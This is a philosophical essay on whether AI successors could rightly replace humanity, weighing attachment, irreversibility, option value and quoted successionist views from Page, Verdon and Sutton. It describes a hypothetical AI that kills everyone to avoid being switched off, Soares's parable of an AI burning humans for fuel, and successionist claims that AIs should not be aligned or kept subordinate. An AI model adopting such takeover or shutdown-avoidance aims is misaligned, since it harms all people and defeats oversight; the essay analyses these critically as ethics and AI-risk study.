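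Consequentialists, who judge actions by how good their outcomes are, might not need a special weight. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) suggests that they can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as a source of value. If humanity's history adds 6 to its original value of 5, humanity is worth 11, and a consequentialist will keep it rather than replace it with machines worth 10. The article adds that we may still feel we have stronger reason to preserve historically significant things than to promote their value.

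Neither suggestion helps much if the machines' future could be enormous. Greaves's fairly conservative estimate was 10¹⁶ future people, whereas some longtermists imagine 10⁵⁸ digital ones. If every life counted equally, *k* would have to be greater than 10⁴². Parents' partiality never has to outweigh numbers this large. Someone who wants to defend humanity against such numbers should find a reason not to add up lives this way.

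### Frick and the value of humanity itself

In "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017), Johann Frick contrasts two explanations of why we should try to ensure that humanity lasts. One is that we have reason to bring about as many happy lives as possible. The other is that humanity has final value and that sustaining it is the appropriate response to this value.

The two can lead to different wishes. Someone who values tigers for their own sake wants there to be tigers in a thousand years, but need not want as many as the world can hold. Similarly, a person could care very much that humanity survives without thinking that a trillion people would be better than ten billion. If we think this way, the sheer number of possible digital people gives us no reason to replace ourselves with them.

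Shiller, however, does not have to appeal to numbers. Suppose that ten billion beings will live in the twenty-third century whatever we do, and we can decide whether they will be humans or happier machines. Frick's rejection of the first explanation does not imply that we should choose the humans. To defend that choice, he would have to say that the final value of humanity outweighs the difference in happiness, so he too would need a view about how large a difference it could outweigh.

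Final value may not be unique to humanity, either. Frick connects humanity's value with capacities such as complex language, moral thought, art and science. If Shiller's assumptions are correct, machines could have all of these, and presumably final value too. But that would not show that they could replace us. Welsh and Basque may both be valuable for their own sake, but new Basque poetry would not make up for the loss of Welsh. Perhaps, though, final value belongs to the existence of some form of life that reasons and makes art. Machines could then keep such life in existence, and nothing of final value would be lost when the last human died.

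Frick's own example of human generations that each start from scratch counts against this last possibility, because those people have the right capacities but he still thinks something important is missing. A thing can have final value partly because of its history, as Nebel says of Princess Diana's dress. If humanity is valuable in this way, machines with no history would be a poor replacement for it, though machines that had learned our history and added to it would be a better one. Frick's argument therefore gives us a clearer reason to prevent an empty Earth than to refuse such successors.

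Shiller considers a related objection, that humans add to the diversity of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. He replies that machines could be much more varied than humans, who have rather similar goals and psychologies. He also suggests that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities, since a species' value is unlikely to depend on having more members than that. Someone who thinks of humanity the way she thinks of tigers may find this suggestion hard to reject, because a few thousand tigers are enough to keep the species going.

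Someone with more particular attachments would want to know who would live in these communities. Ten thousand people could keep humanity alive, but could not keep seven thousand languages in use or play in all the orchestras people love. Still, his suggestion brings Shiller closer to his opponents than he seems to realise. If humans can survive on some of the Earth's resources while machines use the rest, we don't have to choose between humanity and its successors, and the disagreement is about how much each should have.

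Nebel has a different explanation of why we should not treat people as containers of value. He thinks some things, including people and perhaps friendships and works of art, are worth caring about for their own sakes, and that we have reason to preserve them if lasting longer would be good for them. But many philosophers deny that coming into existence can be better for someone than never existing. If they are right, we neither benefit a machine by creating it nor deprive it of anything by not creating it.

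The same is true of human children who are never conceived, so this point does not clearly favor humans. Under Shiller's proposal, no existing person dies early, so Nebel's principle supports preserving humanity only if humanity itself, or something like a tradition, can be better or worse off. Nebel is inclined to think they can. He thinks that ending a friendship is bad for the friendship, and that bulldozing an ecosystem is bad for the ecosystem. Anyone who thinks that things can be good or bad only for beings with feelings will need another reason to reject replacement.

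### Is preferring humans like racism?

Shiller calls attachment to humanity understandable, but he thinks such attachments lead to well-known biases in favour of our own sex, race or species, and that we should do our best to set these biases aside when we assess his argument. Critics call bias in favour of one's own species "speciesism", a word that Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly applied to Elon Musk in an argument about artificial intelligence.

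The philosopher Bernard Williams answered this charge in "The Human Prejudice", a late lecture mainly about how we treat other animals. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of critical teaching notes by Ned Hettinger, quotes his main reply. Williams says people who favour humans need only think that humans are "more important to us", which is hardly surprising, and not that humans are more important in absolute terms, as critics suppose. In his view, there is no cosmic point of view from which humans could be important or unimportant. He would presumably have asked Shiller from whose point of view the world would be better without us.

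Williams also denies that the preference for humans works like racism. "Because they're white" hardly explains why a racist employer prefers white applicants, so he usually has to claim, falsely, that other people are less intelligent or less honest. But "it's a human being" does seem to be a reason. If we hear that a human is trapped in a burning building, we mobilise as many resources as we can to rescue them, without first asking about their abilities.

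Hettinger is unconvinced. He points out that we might not do as much for a person in a permanent vegetative state, so individual characteristics do matter. He also thinks critics of speciesism don't need a cosmic point of view, because people who think other animals matter as much as we do also judge this from a human point of view. And if favouring humans is a form of group loyalty, we need to know which group loyalties are acceptable.

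In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams against similar criticisms from Savulescu and Peter Singer. Savulescu complains that Williams underestimates how much speciesism resembles racism and sexism, and ignores how arbitrary it is to care about species membership. He also objects that Williams relies on internalism about reasons, roughly the view that people's reasons depend on what they already care about. This objection is serious if Williams has nothing to add, because committed racists care about race and so, on this view, would have reasons to favor their own. Scheffler's account is less vulnerable to it because he requires that what a person values really be valuable.

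Someone who prefers humans to their successors may still be prejudiced even if they don't think humans are superior. Not all such preferences are prejudiced, since parents who favour their daughter rarely believe she is the best child in the world, and we don't accuse them of prejudice. But a man might say that he has nothing against other races and simply wants there to be white people in a thousand years. His wish is disturbing, even though he claims no superiority and may never have mistreated anyone. If he would miss a language or a style of music, people of any race could carry it on. If he would miss whiteness itself, it is hard to see what there is to value.

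Someone who wants humanity to continue should be prepared to answer the same question. If she would miss the music, conscious machines might be able to keep playing it, so her love of music does not justify preferring humans. But she can say more about humanity than the man can about whiteness. Human beings are born helpless, grow up, eat together, fall ill and look after one another, and much of what we know about love and grief comes from living this way. She can value this way of life without denying that machines might have one just as good. Her preference is then like the rug owner's, though it would be harder to defend if the machines had come to share most of that life with us.

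Williams ends by imagining visitors from space who look disgusting to us but are wiser and more benevolent than we are. They conclude that things will go better if they remove us. If some humans are tempted to agree, he thinks, the only question left to ask them is which side they are on. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), a blog post about experiments on animals, applies the same question to a war with malevolent aliens. The question is too easy in that case, because anyone may resist murderous invaders, and even a person from another planet could take our side for that reason. Williams's version tests loyalty to humanity better, since the visitors might be right about what would do the most good.

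The question fits Shiller's proposal less well. A human who helped the visitors would be betraying people who wanted to live, but Shiller proposes that people should freely decide to have different successors. Before anyone builds the machines, there is no other side to join, and preferring human children does the machines no injustice because they don't yet exist.

### Successors who already exist

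Once the machines exist, people can wrong them. *Gorgons Visit Earth* argues that a moral civilization of far more advanced aliens would not experiment on humans, because it would recognise that all moral agents are equals. If this principle would protect us from superior aliens, it would also protect machines that were moral agents from us. Machines that could suffer but were not moral agents would at least have a claim not to be treated cruelly. Hettinger notes that Williams himself did not think the human prejudice excused brutality towards other species or complete indifference to their suffering.

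Partiality usually allows us to do more for some people than for others, but not to take from the others what they are owed. If a human and a conscious machine were trapped in a fire and a firefighter could save only one of them, Williams might allow her to save the human, but she could not throw the machine into the fire to clear a path. Similarly, a father may spend his evenings teaching his own children to read, but if he is a judge, he may not favour them in court.

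Suppose humans and machines in a town share a power station, and the human majority votes to switch off some of the machines each winter to heat their own swimming pools. The humans' greater attachment to other humans would not justify the vote, just as a judge's love for his child would not justify a biased ruling. The case would be much harder if there were only enough power to keep one group alive. Attachment might then be an acceptable way to break a tie, though the machines would have attachments too.

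A fair share is also hard to define. If machines could copy themselves in an afternoon, dividing the town's resources equally among its inhabitants would soon leave the humans with almost nothing. The humans could reasonably ask for limits on copying, but not for all the resources, or for the machines to have no successors while humans had as many children as they liked. Shiller's argument does not settle this either. A machine may have a strong claim to go on living well, but it doesn't follow that it can demand that humans have no children.

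Conservatism also gives existing machines some protection. Cohen's bias favours valuable things that already exist, so it would count against scrapping one generation of conscious machines to make room for a better model, and it might even count against removing them to make room for more humans. Nebel discusses a case in which someone has replaced a lost book by Aristotle with a valuable forgery by Averroes, and we can get the original back only by destroying the forgery. He thinks we should recover the original but allows that we may also have reason not to destroy a replacement worth caring about for its own sake. Conscious machines would have a far better claim to be preserved than any forgery, since they could want to live.

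Scheffler's version would take longer to protect the machines, because people take time to become attached to newcomers. Until then, they would have to rely on justice.

Machines might have their own version of the human prejudice. They could admit that humans are just as valuable and still say that machines are more important to them. Humans who agree with Williams could hardly object. But humans and machines could each object if the other took their homes or prevented them from having children.

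## Successors who displace us, and irreversible loss

Suppose a company trains an AI system to design medicines. Training shapes its aims only indirectly, and the system ends up with an aim that nobody chose, such as running as many simulated chemical reactions as possible. It kills everyone, because people use energy and might switch it off, and then runs its simulations for millions of years.

The system is a successor because it outlasts us and takes our place. Killing everyone would be a terrible wrong whatever came next, and for most people that is reason enough to prevent it. But some people think that good enough successors could make up for much of the loss, so we need to know what else would be lost.

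Our attachments give us little reason to take comfort in this successor. It might continue our mathematics if it found mathematics useful, and it might keep our libraries as data. But since nobody chose its aims, it would be a coincidence if they included anything we love. The killing could also spoil any remaining comfort. For example, a composer who hopes later generations will play her quartets would hardly be consoled to learn that her children's murderer would play them.

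### When is extinction an existential catastrophe?

Philosophers usually define an existential catastrophe by its effect on the long-term future. Toby Ord calls it "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Under Bostrom's definition, one occurs if intelligent life that originated on Earth dies out prematurely or permanently loses most of its potential to develop in desirable ways. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him on why his definition doesn't mention our species. He sees no reason to think that the biological concept of a species "tracks what we have reason to value".

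The chemistry system is intelligent life that originated on Earth, at least in Bostrom's broad sense, so such life has not died out. Whether there has been an existential catastrophe therefore depends on what the system does next. If it runs pointless simulations endlessly, there presumably has been one. If it murdered us all but then somehow filled the galaxy with happy artists, there might not have been.

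We might judge some successors differently under Ord's definition. He focuses on humanity because humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, and he counts any new moral agents we give rise to as part of humanity. Machines that were blissfully happy but could not respond to moral reasons would not count, so if they replaced us, humanity's potential would apparently be lost.

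Greaves (2023) is more lenient in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. She thinks humans are special, from an impartial point of view, because we are intelligent and highly sentient. A takeover by an AI with both properties therefore need not be a catastrophe from that point of view. She adds that even a takeover by a non-sentient AI might not be one, if the AI went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

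Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, proposed a definition based on expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by how likely they are. Greaves prefers a refined version. An event is an existential catastrophe, roughly, if

expected value before − expected value after > α × (expected value before − value if humanity painlessly died out at once),

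where α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests that 90 per cent or 50 per cent would be reasonable. If humanity's future is worth 100, immediate extinction is worth 0 and α is 50 per cent, an event is an existential catastrophe if it leaves less than 50. A takeover by successors whose future is worth 120 does not come close.

The deaths themselves matter very little on this measure, because the about 8 billion people alive today are less than a millionth of the 10¹⁶ future people in Greaves's fairly conservative estimate. A murderous AI that then produced a future worth 250 might even count as what Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an "existential eucatastrophe", an event about as good as an existential catastrophe is bad.

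Nobody in this debate says that such murders would be acceptable. Writers on existential risk want a term for events that ruin the long-term future, and that term need not cover everything we have reason to prevent. Even if replacing humanity is not an existential catastrophe, it does not follow that replacing humanity is harmless. Greaves explicitly takes the impartial point of view when she discusses replacement, so her conclusion leaves open what someone attached to humanity should think.

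### Parfit's comparison

In the comparison that Schubert and colleagues adapted for their experiments, Derek Parfit described three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A war that kills 99 per cent of people.
3. A war that kills everyone.

In a world of 8 billion people, a war that kills 99 per cent of them kills 7.92 billion, and a war that kills everyone kills only 80 million more. Parfit nevertheless thought the difference between these two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, because 80 million survivors could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time.

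We can add a fourth outcome, in which an AI kills everyone and survives. For someone who agrees with Parfit because she cares about total happiness, how bad this is depends on the AI's future. If that future would be as happy as ours, the fourth outcome is not much worse than the 99 per cent war, and it could be better. If neither the AI nor anyone it creates feels anything, the fourth outcome is as bad as the war that kills everyone.

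A person might instead agree with Parfit because she is attached to humanity. Some survivors of the 99 per cent war would know our songs and could teach them to their children. She would therefore think the fourth outcome much worse than that war, even if the AI were happy, but she might still think it better than an empty Earth. So we cannot tell from a person's views on Parfit's three outcomes, or on the infertile world, which of these reasons she has.

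### Torres's three positions

In the 2025 article on extinction by superintelligence, Torres considers an AI that kills everyone within a week, for reasons we could never understand. Torres doubts this will happen, but uses the case to compare three positions on human extinction. The positions differ over the process of going extinct and the condition of being extinct, which Torres compares to dying and being dead.

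Equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only insofar as going extinct is bad, which depends on how much people suffer and how many lives end early. Further-loss views add that being extinct is bad because of what never happens afterwards. Pro-extinctionist views hold that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Torres imagines a graph of the badness of a catastrophe against the number of deaths. On nearly all versions of the three positions, the line rises as the deaths approach 100 per cent of humanity. At 100 per cent, it levels off on equivalence views, jumps on further-loss views and falls on pro-extinctionist views.

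The positions differ most clearly if the AI harms nobody. In another of Torres's cases, the AI convinces everyone that having children is wrong, and humanity dies out over 120 years.

| Position | The AI kills everyone violently | The AI persuades everyone not to have children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, because of the suffering and early deaths | Not bad, if the arguments are good and nobody suffers |
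| Further-loss | Very bad, and often mainly because of what is lost afterwards | Still very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist | The killing is very bad, but a world without us is better | Better than continuing |

Few pro-extinctionists would welcome a violent extinction. David Benatar, for example, distinguishes a "killing-extinction" from a "dying-extinction" and accepts only the latter. The Gaia Liberation Front, which regards humans as a cancer on the biosphere, is an exception.

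Torres mostly holds an equivalence view, but stresses that it still gives us very strong reasons to prevent a violent extinction. In an ordinary disaster, people comfort one another by saying that it is not the end of the world. People facing extinction could not say this, so they might suffer a despair that no other catastrophe causes. We would expect this despair if Scheffler's conjecture is right, but equivalence theorists count it only as suffering. They would not object to the loss of humanity if the AI killed everyone instantly and without warning, though most would still object to the deaths. An Epicurean, who thinks that death is not bad for the person who dies, might not object even to the deaths.

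Torres places Scheffler among the further-loss theorists, because so much of what we value would disappear with us. Total utilitarians belong there too, but the further loss that concerns them is lost welfare, which happy machines could make up. Machines could replace singing and family celebrations only if they took up these practices themselves. Torres assumes that the AI has no moral value of its own, which largely sets aside the question of whether successors could make up for either loss.

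If we drop that assumption, an equivalence theorist still has no reason to change her mind about the killing, since good successors do not make the victims suffer less. Pro-extinctionists would be divided, because some want to end suffering and would care whether the machines suffer, while others want to protect nature and would care whether the machines leave the forests alone. Very few of them would welcome an AI that took the Earth apart for materials.

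### Three arguments from irreversibility

Every loss is irreversible in one sense, since the past can't be changed. People who say that replacing humanity would be especially bad because nobody could undo it usually have one of three more specific arguments in mind.

One argument is that extinction would destroy all later value. Humanity could recover from a plague that killed half of all people and still have a long future, but it couldn't recover from extinction. Utilitarians often use this argument, which doesn't require attachment. It depends on how much value is lost, and permanence matters mainly because a permanent loss accumulates over time. Greaves separates permanence from the amount of value lost with the example of a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people, tortures them all, and then dies, after which life returns to normal. The horror lasts less than two centuries,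 but with enough victims it could reduce expected value as much as extinction would. The argument doesn't count much against being replaced by good successors, because most later value would then survive.

A separate argument is that handing the world over to machines could be a mistake we can't correct. Suppose people do so because they expect the machines to be conscious. If they are wrong and no humans remain, nobody can take the world back. But humans who keep the world can still hand it over later if they discover that the machines would be wonderful successors. Keeping the choice open therefore has option value, the value of being able to choose after learning more.

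Lawyers and economists apply the same idea to environmental harm. *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, a 2006 article by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, holds that regulators who do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later. For example, a government might pay to leave a forest standing while biologists find out what lives there. It needs no attachment to the forest to do this. Similarly, someone could want to delay a handover to machines without being attached to humanity, even if she expects the machines to be better than us.

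The remaining argument is that nothing could restore the particular thing we value. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein 2018) observes that some losses are irreparable because nothing can bring back the earlier state, or because whatever we can do is not enough. If a museum loses a Vermeer in a fire, the insurers can pay for another painting of equal value, but nobody can bring back that Vermeer. This argument applies even if we know the successors will be excellent. It depends on our being attached to what would be lost, or at least on Cohen's view that we have reason to keep particular valuable things.

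| Why the irreversible loss matters | Does it apply if the successors are certain to be good? | Does it require attachment? |
|---|---|---|
| All later value is lost | No | No |
| We cannot correct a mistake | No, because there is no mistake to correct | No |
| We cannot restore a particular thing we value | Yes | Yes, or a reason like Cohen's to keep particular things |

A real case may involve all three, so people can agree that a loss is irreversible without agreeing about what would repair it. Suppose the machines kept frozen human embryos and were programmed to revive our species if a test showed that the machines were unconscious. If they were unconscious and the test worked reliably, the revival would correct much of the mistake and restore the species. But the chain of generations would still have a gap, so someone with Scheffler's attachments would consider this only a partial repair.

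A loss also doesn't have to be strictly impossible to reverse. Greaves describes a global dictatorship that has about a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown before humanity ends. She thinks its takeover would still be an existential catastrophe. Similarly, if there were a 1 per cent chance that the machines would bring us back, it would be reckless to treat the handover as a trial period.

### Handing over now or waiting

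We can use invented numbers to see how much the option of waiting is worth. Suppose a human future is worth 100, a future with good successors 120, and a future with worthless successors 0. The chance that the successors will be good is 0.7. For now, suppose also that nobody is attached to humanity and that humans would hand over to them peacefully.

If we hand over now, the expected value is

(0.7 × 120) + (0.3 × 0) = 84.

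Suppose the human future is worth 100, good successors are worth 120, and bad successors are worth nothing. An immediate handover then makes sense only if the chance of good successors is above 100/120, or about 83 per cent. Below that, we should keep the human future even if the successors would probably be better than us.

Handing over now would not count as an existential catastrophe on the expected-value definition, because it gives up only 16 of the 100. But it carries a 30 per cent chance of losing everything, so people who want to avoid that gamble should not rely on the definition to rule it out.

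Now suppose we can wait until we learn what the successors would be like. If they would be good, we hand over, and if they would be worthless, we don't. The expected value is

(0.7 × 120) + (0.3 × 100) = 114,

less the cost of delay. Waiting is better than handing over now as long as the delay costs less than 30. The 114 is also 14 more than the 100 we would get by ruling out successors forever. So a person with no attachment to humanity should pay up to 14 to find out about the machines, and should then be willing to act on what she learns.

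The example assumes that she learns the truth for certain. A more realistic test would make mistakes. Suppose that it passes 90 per cent of good successors and 10 per cent of worthless ones, and that we hand over only to those that pass. The chance of successors that are good and pass is 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63. The chance that they fail, and humans continue, is 0.07 + 0.27, or 0.34. The expected value is then

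(0.63 × 120) + (0.34 × 100) = 109.6.

If the test is right only 70 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives 100.8, which is hardly better than having no test. So waiting to find out is worth little unless we can learn something reliable.

This is worrying if the successors' value depends on whether they are conscious, since a machine's behaviour may be poor evidence of consciousness however long we watch it. Greaves also imagines a dictatorship that has secretly made itself permanent while its subjects go on hoping to overthrow it. She is inclined to say that the catastrophe happens at the takeover, and that people who later discover the truth only learn that it has already happened. Likewise, if we handed the world to unconscious machines, the loss would occur at the handover, and there might never be anyone to discover it.

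### Adding attachment

Suppose now that a woman loves humanity and gives its continuation an extra weight *a*. For her, the human future is worth 100 + *a*. Even if she is certain that the successors will be good, she should hand over only if

120 > 100 + *a*,

which means that *a* must be below 20. If it is above 20, she should keep the human future however much she learns about the successors.

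If *a* is below 20, waiting is worth 114 + 0.3*a* to her, because she keeps humanity in the 30 per cent of cases in which the successors would be worthless. Keeping humanity without inquiring is worth 100 + *a*. So the benefit of inquiring is

(114 + 0.3*a*) − (100 + *a*) = 14 − 0.7*a*.

The option's value is 14 if she has no attachment, 7 if *a* is 10, and 0 if *a* is 20. Attachment lowers that value because the more she loves humanity, the less likely she is to replace it. Someone who says we should wait because we are attached to humanity may be confusing two reasons. Uncertainty is a reason to wait and find out, whereas a strong enough attachment is a reason not to hand over to successors at all.

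Part of her attachment might be to things the successors would continue. Suppose half of it is to the species and half is to human music and science, which good successors would continue. The good successors' future is then worth 120 + *a*/2 to her, and she should accept them if *a* is below 40. She might still want a guarantee that they would continue the music, since machines could be conscious and happy without any interest in it.

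### What the model assumes

The model puts attachment and impartial value on one scale. A utilitarian might object that a person's love of humanity is just one more preference to add to the total, while Cohen would not have supplied a figure at all. It is also unclear whose attachment should count, because the model works out what follows from one person's attachment and has no rule for combining several people's. One person's *a* might be 2 and another's 2,000, and they would have to make the decision together. Averaging everyone's values would let a few people with enormous attachments decide for everyone, while a vote would ignore how strong the attachments are.

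The calculation also assigns the bad outcome, worthless successors, a value of exactly 0, but machines that suffered or caused suffering might be worth far less. If the bad outcome were worth −200, handing over now would be worth only 24, but waiting with a perfect test would still be worth 114.

Another assumption is that humans will be alive and free to choose when the wait ends. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that waiting exposes us to other dangers for longer, although it also gives us time to make the transition to advanced AI safer. In our example, suppose that a disaster such as a nuclear war or pandemic might destroy humanity while we wait, leaving nothing of value. Waiting would still be better than handing over now if the chance of surviving the wait were above 84/114, or about 74 per cent. The risk of such a disaster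 would therefore have to exceed about 26 per cent to justify the gamble of handing over now.

Most importantly, the model assumes that the handover is voluntary. In the chemistry system case, nobody decides to hand over, and everyone dies. People might still decide whether to build a system that could displace them, and the model can represent that decision if we subtract something for the deaths from each outcome in which it displaces them. If we subtracted more than 20, even excellent successors would not be worth having in this way, whether or not we were attached to humanity. Many people would refuse to put a number on the deaths, because they think murder is wrong however much good comes of it.

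### The costs of delay

Waiting could also mean more deaths, because thousands of people die every hour and a superintelligent machine might find cures for ageing and disease. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". He asks what would be best for people who already exist, and argues that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

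To see how he could reach this conclusion, suppose a woman has 40 years left to live, and would live for another 1,400 if superintelligence went well. If she cared only about how long she lived, she should accept any risk of immediate death below

1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 per cent.

Bostrom's own models also account for factors such as how good the extra years would be and how fast safety research improves. For many settings of these models, *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) recommends moving quickly until the technology is capable enough, then pausing briefly before deploying it fully.

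This is a serious reply to anyone who assumes that delay does no harm. But it is not an argument for successors, because neither future machines nor future humans count in it. Bostrom had planned to consider the impersonal perspective as well but left it for future work, according to an introductory note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If we care about later generations, whether human or machine, we cannot treat the death of everyone as just a large number of early deaths.

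The calculation also leaves out much of what living people care about. In an online exchange about *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter pointed out that people want their children to be happy and do not want the world to end. The response was that concern for one's children does favour a longer wait, other things being equal, but concern for one's parents favours a shorter one. The attachments Scheffler describes would presumably favour a longer wait too. A grandmother might give up her own chance of living for centuries if taking it meant risking her grandchildren's future and everything she hoped to pass on to them.

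The mathematician Olle Häggström objects more strongly. In *Full speed ahead*, he describes Bostrom's paper as mostly in favour of speed, and he finds this position abhorrent in present circumstances. One weakness of the comparison with surgery is that a patient normally consents to her own operation, whereas a company that builds superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including people who would prefer an ordinary lifespan to a gamble with their children's lives.

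*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, gives a different reason not to wait. It argues that people do not usually accept devastating losses over the next few decades for the sake of the very distant future, because nobody can predict the consequences that far ahead. This is a good argument against confident claims about the galaxy in a billion years, but a weaker one against the fear that everyone will die in the next few decades, since that would not be a distant consequence. It also counts against replacing us for the sake of the machines' long future, which is at least as hard to predict as our own.

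How long a delay would be worthwhile depends on what people do with the time. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its plan would slow research, make AI laboratories more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. Its researchers do not think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, but they want the world to be ready for it. If the laboratories spent those years making their systems more powerful without understanding them better, people would put up with the drawbacks of waiting and learn very little.

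### Does caring about other minds favour rushing?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that people can care about machines without wanting them to exist as soon as possible. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that they care about minds of every kind, including minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours. They want humanity to build superintelligence one day, but they think that one built in a hurry would probably kill everyone and leave a future with nobody in it worth caring about.

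They argue that a superintelligence might not be conscious, and that even if it were, it probably would not want to fill the universe with flourishing conscious beings, because most possible minds do not want this. It would want resources for its own purposes and would use its head start to stop anyone else from having them. They conclude that people who like the idea of a universe full of strange and varied civilizations should not give control of it to a mind that has no interest in variety.

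Soares illustrates this with a parable. Some engineers assure each other that their AI will have complex values, which they take to be good news. The AI then burns every human for fuel, destroys young alien civilizations, and fills many galaxies with puppet shows. No two puppets say the same thing, but nobody is watching, and the AI feels nothing. The parable shows that complexity isn't enough to make a future good, but not that a real AI would behave this way. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for that elsewhere in the book.

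In terms of the example, they think the chance of good successors is far below 0.7. If it were 0.05, handing over now would be worth only 6, while waiting would be worth

(0.05 × 120) + (0.95 × 100) = 101.

Someone who gives the machines' welfare as much weight as ours should then strongly prefer not to rush. That conclusion doesn't depend entirely on such pessimism, since waiting was also better when the chance was 0.7. To favor rushing, an optimist would need to be almost certain that the successors would be good, or think that we would lose a great deal by waiting or learn nothing from it.

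Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that people must choose between racing ahead and keeping the universe for humans alone. They recommend a "third option" of backing off and finding a saner approach. In the long run, they hope that humans or our descendants will live alongside very different civilizations. They would hate a future in which everyone had to keep twenty-first-century values forever. Someone with Scheffler's attachments could agree, since those attachments are to a humanity that keeps inventing new ways of living.

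Yudkowsky and Soares see no fundamental tension between protecting people alive today and making the long-term future go well for all kinds of minds. If they are right about the danger, this seems right about whether to hurry. But suppose people waited, learned that the machines would be excellent, and found that there was room for either humans or machines but not both. Beneficence would then give them a reason to choose the machines, while love of humanity would give them a reason to choose the humans. Someone who loved humanity could therefore agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about waiting and still refuse to hand over to the machines afterwards.

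## Public proposals to let AI succeed humanity

Several people who build AI or invest in it have said publicly that they would accept machines as our successors. Sigal Samuel calls such people "AI successionists" and warns about them in the Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). By her definition, which Torres (2026) quotes in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, successionists think AI is our "rightful heir" and that we should hand the world over to it, even if we go extinct. Because they believe AIs could become our moral superiors, they think it wrong to keep them subordinate, or even to align them with human values.

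People who publicly propose letting AI succeed humanity disagree about what a successor must be like and whether humans should live on beside it. Some appeal to impartial value, some say that nobody can prevent the change, and some compare the machines to our children.

### Page and Musk

The best-known dispute took place at Elon Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015. According to a press report quoted in Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), Google co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of being a "specieist" who preferred humans to future digital life forms. Musk agreed that he was pro-human and added, "I fucking like humanity, dude."

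Musk told the story again in April 2026, as a witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine "so long as artificial intelligence survives" (The Indian Express, *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*). This is Musk's version, and it helped him explain to the jury why he had wanted OpenAI to be a charity. CNN had asked Google for comment (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026, *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*).

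Torres quotes a fuller paraphrase of Page's argument in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. According to it, digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and things will almost certainly turn out well as long as we neither hold digital minds back nor make slaves of them. The paraphrase includes no requirement that the machines have any trait beyond being digital minds, or that humans disappear.

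Even if AI succession is natural, that doesn't make it desirable, since smallpox was natural too. The point about slavery is better, because it would be wrong to enslave conscious machines once they existed. But this gives us no reason to build them, and we could free them without letting them take humanity's place.

Musk's reply at the party was also more defensible than it sounds. He said that he liked humanity, which does not imply that humans are superior. Bernard Williams defended what he called the human prejudice in much the same way.

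### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", is a movement that wants to develop AI as fast as possible. One of its websites describes progress as inevitable and includes the line, "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure." The movement's leading thinker is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts online as "Beff Jezos". According to Truthdig, when someone asked him whether the consciousness that e/acc hopes to preserve must be human, he said that it need not be and that he was working on moving "the light of consciousness to inorganic matter".

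Verdon's successors must therefore be conscious, but he is less clear about what he expects to happen to humans. In an interview, he said that our genes incline us to favour our family, tribe, nation and finally "team human", but that there is no guarantee our team will always win. He also thinks that humans are badly adapted to other planets, and that some other form of life will therefore travel to the stars.

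He may be right about who will settle other planets, but that leaves open who should have the Earth. The remark about winning is weaker, because a person does not have to change sides just because their own side might lose.

Other accelerationists deny that they want to replace anyone. One issue of the e/acc newsletter answers "No" to the question "Do you want to get rid of humans?" and adds that "we love humans". The investor Garry Tan says more technology means more humans as well as more AIs. Marc Andreessen, another investor, says the "techno-capital machine" may be the most pro-human thing there is, because it works for us.

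Torres suspects that these denials are marketing, and points out that another issue of the newsletter says e/acc "isn't human-centric". Torres may be right, but nobody has the authority to settle what a loose movement believes. Tan and Verdon may want different futures. Someone who loves humanity could support Tan's future if she thought it likely.

### Sutton and the appeal to inevitability

Richard Sutton is a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems by rewarding them. Torres quotes him as saying that "succession to AI is inevitable", that machines may "displace us from existence", and that we should not resist.

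The last claim does not follow from the others. Everyone will die, but that is no reason to refuse antibiotics. If people could delay succession by a century, several more generations could live full lives and teach their children what they knew. If nobody could delay it at all, resistance would be futile, but Sutton would still have to explain what was wrong with it. He could say that resistance would make the machines hostile or that succession is good, but he would need to defend either claim separately.

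In a 1989 article, Hans Moravec cheerfully predicted that humanity would last no more than another hundred years, then suggested how to help machines replace it. Helping makes sense only if it would change when the machines arrived or what they were like, and in that case people have a choice to make.

Not everyone who thinks AI succession is inevitable welcomes it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who expects AI to rule us permanently and hopes it will be benevolent. He says this is not his preferred outcome, but that we can no longer stop superintelligence and that he fears our deaths more. He gives no reason to want machine successors, so counting him as an advocate would be misleading.

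Sutton also argues, in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), that biological extinction is "not the point". He says what matters is the light of humanity, including our understanding, our intelligence and perhaps our consciousness, which "can go on without meat humans".

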